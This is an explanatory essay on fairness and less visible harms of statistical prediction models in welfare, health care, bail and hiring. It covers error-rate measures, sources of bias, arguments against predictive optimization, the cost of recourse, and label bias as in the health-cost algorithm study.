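# Less Visible Harms of Prediction Models and How They Are Found Before Deployment

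## What a prediction model does, and the harms a simple discrimination check misses

A prediction model is a statistical rule that turns what an organisation knows about a person into a numerical estimate of something it does not know. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay, hospitals to estimate who will fall ill, employers to estimate who will do well in a job, and public agencies to pick out claims that look wrong. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) describe the data as a table in which each row is a person and each column is a measurement. Software searches the table for patterns that fit these people as a whole. The organisation then assumes that a new person will follow the same patterns, which the authors call a leap of faith. Insurers and lenders were making this assumption long before machine learning, and much of what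 vendors now sell as artificial intelligence is statistics that has hardly changed in decades.

The quickest way to check a prediction model for discrimination is to see whether race or sex is among its inputs and to compare how often the organisation selects people from each group. A model can pass both checks and still do considerable harm.

### From records to a decision

A hypothetical benefits office receives more applications than its investigators can examine. It wants to know which applications would lead it to pay applicants money they are not entitled to. This is the construct, the thing the office cares about, but no database records it. The office does have several years of files on applications that investigators examined, each marked with whether they recorded an overpayment. It trains its model to predict these recorded overpayments, which are the proxy target, in place of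 the construct.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) sets out the usual steps in building a model, using loans as the example, and the benefits office would follow much the same ones. Staff choose the inputs, such as income, household size, postcode and the number of recent changes of address. They fill gaps in the records and merge fine categories into broad ones. Then they divide the records into three sets. In Suresh and Guttag's example, 600 of 1,000 records are for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for a final test. Training adjusts the model until its predictions are as close as possible, on average, to the recorded outcomes.

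The model gives each new application a score, here a probability between 0 and 1. The office sets a threshold and sends every application that scores above it to an investigator. Someone also has to decide what the investigator sees on the screen and whether an applicant can contest the result.

### Counting right and wrong predictions

Suppose the model scores 1,000 new applicants and the office, for once, investigates all of them, so that it learns the truth about each.

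| | Wrong payment | No wrong payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 (true positives) | 92 (false positives) | 140 |
| Not flagged | 32 (false negatives) | 828 (true negatives) | 860 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the model predicts the outcome. A false positive is an applicant whom the office flags even though the claim is in order, and a false negative is a wrong payment that the office does not flag. Most measures in this field are fractions calculated from counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

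| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group with the outcome | 80 / 1,000 | 8 percent |
| Detection rate: among people with the outcome, the share flagged (also recall or true positive rate) | 48 / 80 | 60 percent |
| False positive rate: among people without the outcome, the share wrongly flagged | 92 / 920 | 10 percent |
| False discovery rate: among people flagged, the share wrongly flagged | 92 / 140 | 66 percent |
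| False positive share: among all people in the group, the share wrongly flagged | 92 / 1,000 | 9.2 percent |

The last three rows count the same 92 people and differ only in what they divide by. The office could truthfully say that it wrongly flags one honest applicant in ten, and a critic could truthfully say that about two in three flags are wrong. Even careful writers confuse the terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the "false positive rate" as wrong flags divided by all flags, which is the false discovery rate, so it helps to check the denominator before comparing two figures. The gap between 10 and 66 percent comes from the low base rate, since 920 of the applicants are honest and only 80 are not. Accuracy is misleading here because the model is right about 876 of the 1,000 applicants, or 87.6 percent, while an office that flagged nobody would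 be right about 92 percent.

In normal operation, the office would investigate only the 140 people it flagged. It could then calculate the false discovery rate, but not the false positive rate or the detection rate, because both require knowing the truth about people it did not investigate.

All of these figures except the base rate change with the threshold. If the office lowers the threshold enough to flag 300 people, it might catch 64 of the 80 wrong payments and wrongly flag 236 applicants. Detection rises to 80 percent and the false positive rate to 26 percent. Statistics cannot determine which threshold is better. The Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter on risk models in public policy, therefore advises starting from the policy's goals and then choosing the measure.

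Two further measures assess the scores themselves and don't depend on the threshold. A model is calibrated if, among people given a risk of 20 percent, about 20 percent have the outcome, and likewise for other risks. If 50 applicants score 0.20, about ten should turn out to have a wrong payment. A calibrated model will therefore give fairly high scores to many people who have done nothing wrong. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it. The 80 and the 920 make 73,600 such pairs, and if the model ranks 60,352 of them correctly, its AUC is 0.82. A model that ranked at random would get 0.5. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so reading only one can mislead. For example, halving every score from a calibrated model leaves the AUC unchanged, because the ranking is the same, but the ten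 in 50 applicants with a wrong payment would now have a stated risk of 10 percent instead of 20.

### The simple check

The law forbids treating people differently without justification because of a protected trait, such as race, sex or disability. The first half of the simple check is to look for such traits in the list of inputs. It rests on the idea that a model cannot discriminate by race if race is not an input, which the Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* call a folk theory. The notes rate this check as the easiest to do and the hardest to defend.

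The second half compares selection rates, usually with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. US federal guidelines on hiring procedures treat a value below 0.8 as a warning sign. The calculation is still widely used, but the guidelines' future is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment law, and the National Law Review reported that the federal employment commission planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, effective January 2027.

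The impact ratio needs some care outside hiring, because people may not want to be selected. Suppose the benefits office flags 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of another. If we compare the shares who are flagged, the ratio is 0.5, a clear warning. If we compare the shares who are not flagged, it is 80 over 90, or 0.89, and the model passes.

If the 1,000 applicants are 500 men and 500 women, and the office flags 70 of each without using sex as an input, the impact ratio is exactly 1. In this example, 56 men and 24 women had wrong payments, and the office flagged 38 of those men but only 10 of those women. It therefore wrongly flagged 32 of the 444 men whose claims were in order, about 7 percent, and 60 of the 476 women whose claims were in order, about 13 percent. Barocas and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy any one of the standard statistical criteria and still be blatantly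 unfair. The office could get the same impact ratio by studying the men's files closely and choosing the 70 women by lot.

### Where harm enters

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have studied gaps in a model's results more than anything else, although problems arise at every step from framing the question to using the answer. Suresh and Guttag use two imaginary colleagues to show why it matters where a problem arises. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. Her data include too few women, so the model improves when she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains it. Her co-worker finds that his model for screening job applicants rates women lower. He also adds records of women, but nothing changes because the ratings in his data come from people who marked women down, and the new records contain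 the same prejudice.

If X is the facts about people that matter and Y is the outcome the office cares about, the office wants a function from X to Y. But it can only train a function from X′, the measured inputs, to Y′, the recorded outcome, using a sample of the population. Collecting more data changes the sample but does not reduce the difference between Y and Y′.

Suresh and Guttag name seven sources of harm, which they call biases, and arrange them by the stage of the work at which they enter. The first, historical bias, exists before anyone collects data, because even perfectly accurate records can reflect an unjust world. Proxy variables are inputs that carry information about a trait the model is not given. They fit best under historical bias, though the paper gives them no separate heading. For example, a postcode carries information about ethnicity where ethnic groups live apart,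 and checking whether ethnicity is in the list of inputs will not reveal this.

The next problem is representation bias, which occurs when the sample omits or underrepresents part of the population. The benefits office has outcomes only for people someone chose to investigate, and a table of selection rates doesn't show who is missing.

Measurement bias concerns the difference between Y and Y′. Recorded overpayments include both fraud and honest mistakes on a long form, so the model may learn to identify people who struggle with forms, and equal selection rates would not reveal that it was predicting the wrong outcome. A US health-care algorithm made this kind of mistake by predicting the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it. Suresh and Guttag use "proxy" for any measurement that stands in for something else, whether an input or an outcome. Because failures in inputs and outcomes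 need different remedies, it is clearer to use "proxy variable" for the input and "proxy target" for the outcome.

Two more sources arise when the model is built. Aggregation bias arises when one rule is applied to groups for whom the same input means different things. An income that varies from month to month may be a reason to recheck a salaried clerk's claim, but it is normal for a fruit picker. Learning bias arises when the training objective widens gaps between groups, for instance because a model of limited size keeps the patterns of common cases and drops those of rare ones. Either bias can produce unequal errors even when selection rates are equal, as with the men and women above.

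Evaluation bias comes from how a model is tested. Suresh and Guttag cite two standard collections of face images in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 percent of the pictures. Commercial face-analysis software performed drastically worse on dark-skinned women, but tests on such collections did not reveal this. Averages over broad groups also hide disparities. For example, a model's results can look fair for women overall but be poor for disabled women.

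The last source is deployment bias, a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and the way people use it. Suresh and Guttag focus mostly on models that developers test as if they ran on their own, but whose scores are then used by officials who trust them too much or too selectively. *ECHO* (2025), a more recent framework for anticipating harm that uses the same life-cycle scheme, stresses the opposite problem, in which a tool meant to assist people ends up making the decisions. The stages also form a loop, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of a factory that monitors one site more closely, records more mistakes there, and therefore monitors it more closely still. Predictions can change later outcomes in this way, and a selection rate measured once, before launch, cannot show that change.

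Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the categories in their scheme overlap. They chose not to include a checklist of remedies because they didn't want to imply that a general one exists. Reviewers can use the scheme to avoid treating every gap as a shortage of data.

### Losing something, and being wrongly suspected

The harms also differ in kind. Suresh and Guttag use a distinction from Solon Barocas and colleagues between allocative harm, which withholds opportunities or resources, and representational harm, which stigmatises or stereotypes a group. They say people mostly think of allocative harm because it is easier to measure. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, includes both and adds three others: worse service for some users, damage to relationships between people, and damage to society.

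For the benefits office, the important distinction is between refusing someone money and wrongly investigating them. The 92 applicants who were wrongly flagged may all get their benefit in the end, but an official may first have gone through their bank statements, visited their home or asked a landlord who sleeps there. An audit that counted only approvals and refusals would show no harm to any of them.

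The harm an error does depends on the action that follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone falsely flagged has a grievance if the flag sends them to jail, but hardly one if it leads to an offer of helpful services. If the benefits office used its scores to offer help with the form, the 92 would lose a few minutes, and the 32 it missed would be the ones with reason to complain. The harm also varies from person to person. A three-week payment delay is a nuisance to somebody with savings but may mean unpaid rent for somebody without.

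Some wrongs involve no comparison between groups. The encyclopedia gives inaccuracy and inscrutability as examples, since a person may object to being judged by a poor or unintelligible procedure, however it treated everyone else. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, takes this objection much further. He argues that even if reporters had found no racial gap in COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, it would still be an open question whether a state may lock people up for crimes it expects them to commit. He also describes job applicants who have to perform for software that rates their personality. One version gave the same video a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf. In his view, such tools demean all the candidates, including those who get the job. He is also troubled by welfare systems that accuse people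 of fraud based on flawed data and allow them no appeal.

Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook quoted at the start, thinks the search for gaps between groups has drawn attention away from these questions. Vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed an independent audit of whether their products work, and outside researchers and journalists have been able to test such tools only a few times. He grants that the search has had results, including Amazon's decision to scrap a CV screener that was biased by gender. His argument is a better reason to go beyond comparisons between groups than to abandon them, since without one nobody would learn that the benefits office wrongly suspects women nearly twice as often as men. But the office could pass that comparison by making the two rates equal, without giving anyone a way to contest a flag.

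## Deciding whether a prediction should drive the decision at all

A review can find that a prediction model is unnecessary before anyone opens a dataset. The benefits office assumed from the start that the way to reduce wrong payments was to predict which applications would lead to one. It could instead have simplified the form or checked a random sample of claims. If either would work as well, there is little point in measuring a model's error rates. Asking whether a model is needed is also much easier before the office has bought software and retrained its staff.

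### The case against predicting individuals

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument for stopping at this point. It addresses cases where machine learning produces the decision rule, the rule predicts a future outcome, and an organisation uses the prediction to decide about an individual. In the paper's example of college admissions, a college that admits everyone above a certain test score falls outside this definition because people wrote the rule. A college that trains a model on its admissions officers' past choices also falls outside it, because the model copies their judgment instead of predicting an outcome. A college that uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and selects on that basis meets the definition, as does the benefits office with its scores.

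To see how common it is for predictions to drive decisions about people, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 news reports, papers, web pages and modelling contests and found 47 likely examples. They picked eight that were in use, well documented and important in people's lives. These predict pretrial risk (COMPAS), child maltreatment (the Allegheny Family Screening Tool), job performance (HireVue), school dropout (EAB Navigate), creditworthiness (Upstart), suicide (Facebook), medical risk (Optum ImpactPro) and life insurance risk (Velogica). The developers commonly promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to those promises and argue that no redesign can resolve the objections without losing what made the approach attractive.

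A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Two students may have the same high risk of dropping out, but if one is failing and the other is moving to another city, tutoring would help only the first. A decision can also change the outcome. For example, setting a high bail because of a high risk score can make reoffending more likely. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that many policy problems need only a forecast, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. Their main example was withholding hip and knee replacements from patients likely to die within a year. By their figures, reallocating the riskiest tenth of operations would prevent 10,512 futile ones and postpone 38,533 for people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation.

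Two more objections concern the data. The recorded outcome may differ from the one that matters, since courts can count arrests but not crimes. The people a model is used on may also differ from those in its training data. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, using 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

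Much of what happens to people is hard to predict, even with good data. One study found that a model with two inputs did about as well as the recidivism prediction tool COMPAS, which had 137. The health-software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis predictor, but outside researchers measured 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the version meant to work at every hospital. The errors may also affect some groups more than others, in ways that adjusting the algorithm cannot fully fix.

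The remaining objections are that people can rarely contest a score and that they adapt to it. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and most can guess which answer is safer. A proposed US score for allocating kidneys was rejected partly because it would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after themselves, since it favoured patients whose kidneys failed young.

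Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every case, 56 combinations in all. The evidence is partial or circumstantial in 34 of them, including every one for Velogica. They attribute this to the developers' secrecy and the lack of published research, which is reasonable. But for several tools, they have therefore shown only that nobody has answered the objection, not that the tool fails. They also drew the objections from past controversies, so we should expect a famous controversy like COMPAS to fit them well.

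The evidence better supports their practical proposal, which is to shift the burden of proof. Outsiders now have to show that a tool does harm. Wang and colleagues would presume it illegitimate until its developers and users had answered 27 questions based on the seven objections. The presumption is stronger when a government makes the decision, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention. A travel agency that predicts who will soon want a holiday has much less to justify.

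### Fairness belongs to the whole decision

Narayanan, one of the four authors, later extended the argument by imagining a version of COMPAS whose errors did not differ by race. That would resolve the complaint that the tool treats some defendants worse than others, but a defendant could still object that the state owes everyone a decision they can understand and challenge. Neighbourhoods would still be harmed when many of their residents are in jail, and risk scores might still delay deeper reform of the courts.

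He concludes that fairness is a property of the whole arrangement, including the institution, the officials who read the scores and the people they decide about. Asking whether the algorithm itself is fair is therefore a category error, like asking whether a thermometer is a good doctor. His example is Kentucky, where releases rose more for white defendants than for black defendants after the state introduced risk scores. Within any one county, though, releases rose about equally for both. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, which no one could have found by examining only the scores.

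"Category error" may be too strong, because error rates are facts about a model and Narayanan himself accepts them as diagnostics. But if the argument is right, a reviewer should ask, before looking at the model, for a description of who will see the score, what they may do with it, and what then happens to the person scored.

### What happens without the model

Rejecting a model leaves the decision to someone or something else, and people have a poor record at this kind of prediction. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by adding up points for 21 yes-or-no factors. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. A review of 136 later comparisons found that mechanical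 rules beat expert judgment by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them and came within about five points in another 48 percent. Experts were clearly better in fewer than 6 percent.

Recht thinks this result nearly follows from how the contest is set up. If the outcome is yes or no, both sides get the same data, and success is judged only on average, then the best prediction for each person depends only on how often the outcome occurred among people with the same data. A statistical rule estimates that rate. An expert may notice that a man who goes to the cinema every Friday has just broken his leg, but such insights count only if they raise average success. Recht also warns that rules become less accurate as populations change, that professionals who defer to them lose skill, and that the person being judged cares about their own case, not the average.

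The objection that COMPAS does no better than amateurs has also weakened. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment behind this objection and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such prompt feedback.

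Professional judges are inconsistent too. Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* that Rambachan, an MIT economist, analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and found that at least 32 percent of judges made choices that did not fit expected utility maximisation, the standard model of someone who weighs risks and consequences consistently. A model gives the same answer to the same inputs, and an auditor can run it on thousands of cases. Wang and colleagues grant that formalising a decision makes discrimination easier to see. That advantage disappears if the vendor keeps the model secret.

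When there are more applicants than places, someone has to choose among them, but the choice need not rest on a score. *Against Predictive Optimization* recommends considering a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or priority by broad category. Early in the pandemic, for example, US states offered scarce Covid-19 vaccines to health workers and older people first, under rules that anyone could understand and argue about. However, well-organised groups can gain higher priority by lobbying when places are allocated by category. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points to lotteries in health care, housing and research funding, but acknowledges that researchers still know too little about how they compare with prediction.

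### The bail simulation and its missing threshold

The best early evidence that a model could improve on human decisions comes from bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, which Narayanan calls a landmark paper, simulated using predicted risk instead of judges' decisions to determine who waited for trial in jail. One version jailed as many people as the judges had and cut crime by up to 24.7 percent. Another kept crime at the same level and jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people. The researchers reported that such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. They also found that judges appeared to respond to noise as if it were signal.

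These effects are large, though the simulation assumes that judges would follow the ranking. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the researchers built the model to predict failure to appear in court, the only legal ground for such decisions in New York City's non-felony cases. The digest also says that, for simplicity, they left out whether a judge should set bail and how much, although money bail is one of the main things judges decide.

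Each headline figure also holds constant either the number of people the judges jailed or the amount of crime that followed. The simulation therefore shows how to do better at a given level of detention, but not what level is right or whether the court should detain anyone because of predicted crime. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to answer those questions by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents thought even short jail stays were so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose that much risk. Answers to hypothetical choices are rough, but if these are even nearly right, a better ranking of defendants would not justify detaining them.

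### Questions to answer in writing

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) proposes questions for deciding whether to build a model. Developers, managers, front-line staff and community members would discuss the questions and write down their answers. Coston and colleagues avoid yes-or-no checklists because they think checklists assume that the product will launch and encourage people to brush concerns aside.

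The group first describes the decision, then considers what they would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future. For a child-protection hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate, they might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Next they list the outcomes in their records, such as whether someone calls the hotline about the child again. People may call again when nothing is wrong, or fail to call when something is. They are also more likely to report poor families and families of colour again, whatever the true risk. The difference between the oracle's answer and the record concerns construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is supposed to.

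Coston and colleagues use "internal validity" to mean that there is a defensible reason to think each input bears on the outcome. A previous finding of neglect plausibly does. Attempts to predict criminality from photographs of faces fail this test. External validity concerns whether the model will work on the people it will be used on. In their example, the records run from 2015 to 2020, but from 2019 the law required teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse, so later calls differ from earlier ones. Finally, the group has to say what it expects the model to add and whether that benefit justifies using the model despite the mismatches the group has found.

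If nobody at the benefits office can explain why recorded overpayments are a reasonable guide to the wrong payments it wants to prevent, the project should stop. The questions have no pass mark, since some mismatch always exists, and an organisation determined to go ahead can write plausible answers. Coston and colleagues present the questions as a sketch to develop with practitioners, and say that validity alone does not justify using a model.

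### A better model or more places

Even a valid model may be a poor use of money. Suppose the benefits office has 50 appointments for help with the form and offers them to the applicants with the highest scores out of 1,000. Of those 50 people, 20 would otherwise receive a wrong payment. The office could spend its leftover money on better data, which would raise the number of such people it reaches from 20 to 25, or on 20 more appointments. The next 20 people in the ranking include seven who need the help, so the extra appointments would raise the number to 27. If appointments cost twice as much, the money would buy only ten and reach three or four more people, so buying better data would help more people.

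The answer also depends on how many appointments the office already has. With 300, it reaches 64 of the 80 people who need help. Twenty more appointments would go to people far down the ranking and might reach one of the remaining 16. A better model would improve the choice of all 300 people and might reach four of those 16.

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turns this comparison into a number, the prediction-access ratio. It is the gain from a small increase in places divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. If the benefit of help varies between people along a normal curve, he shows that

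ratio = √(share of variance explained) / share of people served

If a model explains 4 percent of the variation and the programme serves 5 percent of people, the ratio is √0.04 / 0.05 = 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. Adding places is then a better use of money than improving prediction, unless it costs more than four times as much as a comparable improvement. When the benefit is all or nothing, such as finding a job, the ratio is almost always even higher.

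Results from real data are broadly similar. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) used records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long each would be out of work. The model explained 15 percent of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. An office that used it to choose a tenth of jobseekers for support would reach 28 percent of those who stayed unemployed for over a year, rising to 56 percent if it could support a quarter. Better prediction mattered most when the model explained almost none or almost all of the variation. A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper did only 1 to 8 percent worse than the complex model at finding the people most in need.

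But the result can change with the definition of success. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated cash transfers in Ethiopia, where surveying a household to estimate its poverty costs about 13 dollars and a transfer is 100 dollars. If the aim is to reach as many poor households as possible, surveys and transfers should grow together. If helping the very poorest matters more, much of the early budget should go to surveys. An organisation therefore cannot judge how much a better model is worth until it has settled its aim.

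The decision may not require ranking individuals at all. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises work showing that choosing individuals beats choosing whole units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. That result comes from a simple mathematical model. A study of eviction prevention cited by Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues found that outreach to individuals worked substantially better than outreach by neighbourhood.

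Perdomo restricts his results to planners who know their costs and are allocating something that benefits most of the people who get it. The results would not apply if the benefits office went back to using its scores for investigations, because investigating more people would burden them.

### Reasons, corrections and appeals

When an organisation acts against someone because of a score, that person needs to know the reasons, to see and correct the data, and to reach a person who can change the decision. Wang and colleagues judged that none of their eight cases offered this satisfactorily. Errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants cannot change the information the tool uses. A glitch in the Allegheny tool gave some families the wrong risk score, and they could not object because they did not know about the error.

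These protections are expensive because staff have to explain the model, look into disputed records and hear appeals. Organisations often buy a model to replace that staff time. If half of the 92 applicants whom the benefits office wrongly flagged were to appeal, and each appeal took four hours, the office would need 184 hours of work for every 1,000 applications. The initial estimate of savings should include those hours. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and, when errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision. In his experience, getting organisations to add real appeals has been much harder than getting them to fix a statistical gap. A simpler model lowers the cost, since a caseworker can explain a one-page decision tree to an applicant.

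The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows what can happen without these protections. In the 2010s, Dutch authorities used an automated system in pursuing benefit fraud and wrongly accused 30,000 parents. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The parents had no effective way to contest the accusations, and Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to this lack of recourse. A working appeals process could have exposed the false accusations, whether they came from a score or an official.

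Amnesty International thinks the Dutch government has shown that it cannot properly use prediction models to detect fraud and might do better to stop. Hilde Weerts, who advised the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on discrimination by algorithms, partly agrees in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. She believes careful use is possible in some cases, but doubts that it is always efficient, given what it costs to develop and run a model and involve the necessary experts. She suggests that preventing fraud in the first place might be better.

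## Checking what the model is trained to predict

An organisation that goes ahead with a model should check the proxy target first, because later tests of accuracy and fairness usually treat the target as the truth. It can be hard to find out what the target is. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health-care organisations, imagines a reviewer who asks a hospital team what its "risk engine" predicts and is told by the team's leader that it predicts risk. The reviewer has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that the score is a forecast of each patient's medical costs over the next year.

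### How the check works

The reviewer first writes down the construct, meaning what the score is supposed to measure, in terms of the decision it will inform. For a hospital with a few places on an extra-care programme, "health" is too vague, and the construct should be whether a patient has needs that extra care could meet. A benefits office should say whether it wants to prevent all wrong payments or only those above a certain sum.

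The reviewer next lists the recorded outcomes that could stand for the construct. The office might have records of overpayments that investigators reported, overpayments upheld on appeal, and convictions for fraud. For each outcome, the reviewer asks who would fit the construct but not have the record. An applicant whom nobody investigated can't have a recorded overpayment, and one with a good lawyer may escape conviction. The reviewer also asks who would have the record without fitting the construct, such as an applicant whose appeal later shows that the investigator was wrong.

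The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* has a table of mismatches that its authors found in US health care. These are four of them:

| Decision | Construct | Proxy target | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets extra care | Health needs | Total cost of care | Sick patients who get less treatment cost less |
| Who sees a doctor first in an emergency department | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts, depending on race and insurance |
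| How to schedule clinic appointments | Choosing not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients want to come but cannot get there |
| Who gets preventive care | A new disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |

Some people at high risk have no bad outcome on record because they got help in time. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate than the general population, but only because doctors treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to allocate beds would have given these patients low priority. The doctors needed to know who would be in danger without special treatment, which hospitals don't record.

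Finally, the reviewer compares people from different groups who have the same score, using an independent measure of the construct that the same process has not distorted. The playbook recommends plotting the average of this measure against score decile or percentile, with a separate line for each group. If the lines differ, people with the same score have different needs, and one group has to be worse off than another to get the same help.

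This chart is best drawn first with the proxy target on the vertical axis, then with a measure of the construct. If the groups' lines coincide on the first chart but separate on the second, the problem is the target. If they are apart on both, the model may simply predict badly for one group.

### Why accuracy tests miss label bias

Every proxy target contains errors, but not every error is label bias. If a careless clerk loses one file in ten, whoever it belongs to, the model gets worse without favouring anyone. Label bias means that the errors depend on the group. With Y for the construct, Y′ for the proxy target and A for the group, a target has label bias when

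P(Y′ | Y, A = a) ≠ P(Y′ | Y, A = b)

Some records follow from the construct they stand for, as a diagnosis follows from a disease. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) treats such a record as a biased target if people for whom the construct is the same have different chances of getting the record, depending on their group. When the recorded event comes first and leads to the outcome, as missed rent may lead to eviction, the paper reverses the condition, so the target is biased if people with the same record have different chances of the outcome, depending on their group.

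Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 applicants who rent and 1,000 who own their homes, with 100 wrong payments in each group. Investigators find 80 of the tenants' wrong payments, because landlords tell them who lives at the address, but only 50 of the homeowners'. They never record a correct payment as wrong. If a model is trained on these records and its inputs reveal who rents, it will give tenants an average score of 0.08 and homeowners 0.05.

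The model is perfectly calibrated for both groups when the office tests it against its records, but those records leave out the cases investigators miss. Investigators find 80 percent of cases among tenants and 50 percent among homeowners. If these shares are the same at every score, a person's real risk is their score divided by the share found in their group. A score of 0.08 then means a real risk of 10 percent for a tenant (0.08 / 0.8) and 16 percent for a homeowner (0.08 / 0.5). A threshold of 0.08 therefore exposes tenants to investigation at a lower real risk than homeowners.

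More testing against the records would not help, because calibration, AUC and error rates use only the score, the record and the group. Suppose instead that tenants really had 80 wrong payments and homeowners 50, and that investigators found every one. The files would be the same, and so would the test results.

Correcting a gap between groups in the proxy target can widen the gap in the health needs it stands for. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model to predict medical spending, using synthetic records modelled on those of a real hospital. At the score where doctors would start to consider a patient for extra care, White patients later cost more than Black patients. Adding race as an input removed this difference, so the model looked fair. But Black patients already had more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, and adding race widened that difference.

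How much label bias gets into a model depends partly on its inputs. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses a simple case where the labels favour applicants of one gender. The bias added to the model equals that advantage multiplied by how strongly the application reveals the applicant's gender. The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) fit this result. Label bias did the most harm in datasets whose inputs strongly revealed a protected trait, and even the maximum amount made no significant difference in two datasets whose inputs revealed little. Leaving out inputs that reveal the trait can therefore reduce the harm, but the labels the model is trained to predict are still biased.

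### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of label bias is a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and additional appointments. By industry estimates, organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the model's inputs, target and scores, along with health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Outsiders can rarely see all of these for a model in use. For the extra-care programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

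The model predicted a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and race was not an input. A reviewer who checked only the accuracy of these predictions would have passed the model, because it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

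The researchers then compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. This gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, but poorer people may still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. The researchers also cite evidence of mistrust and of doctors treating Black patients differently. A model that predicts costs accurately will reproduce these differences in spending.

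The researchers ran a simulation to measure the effect on who got help. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

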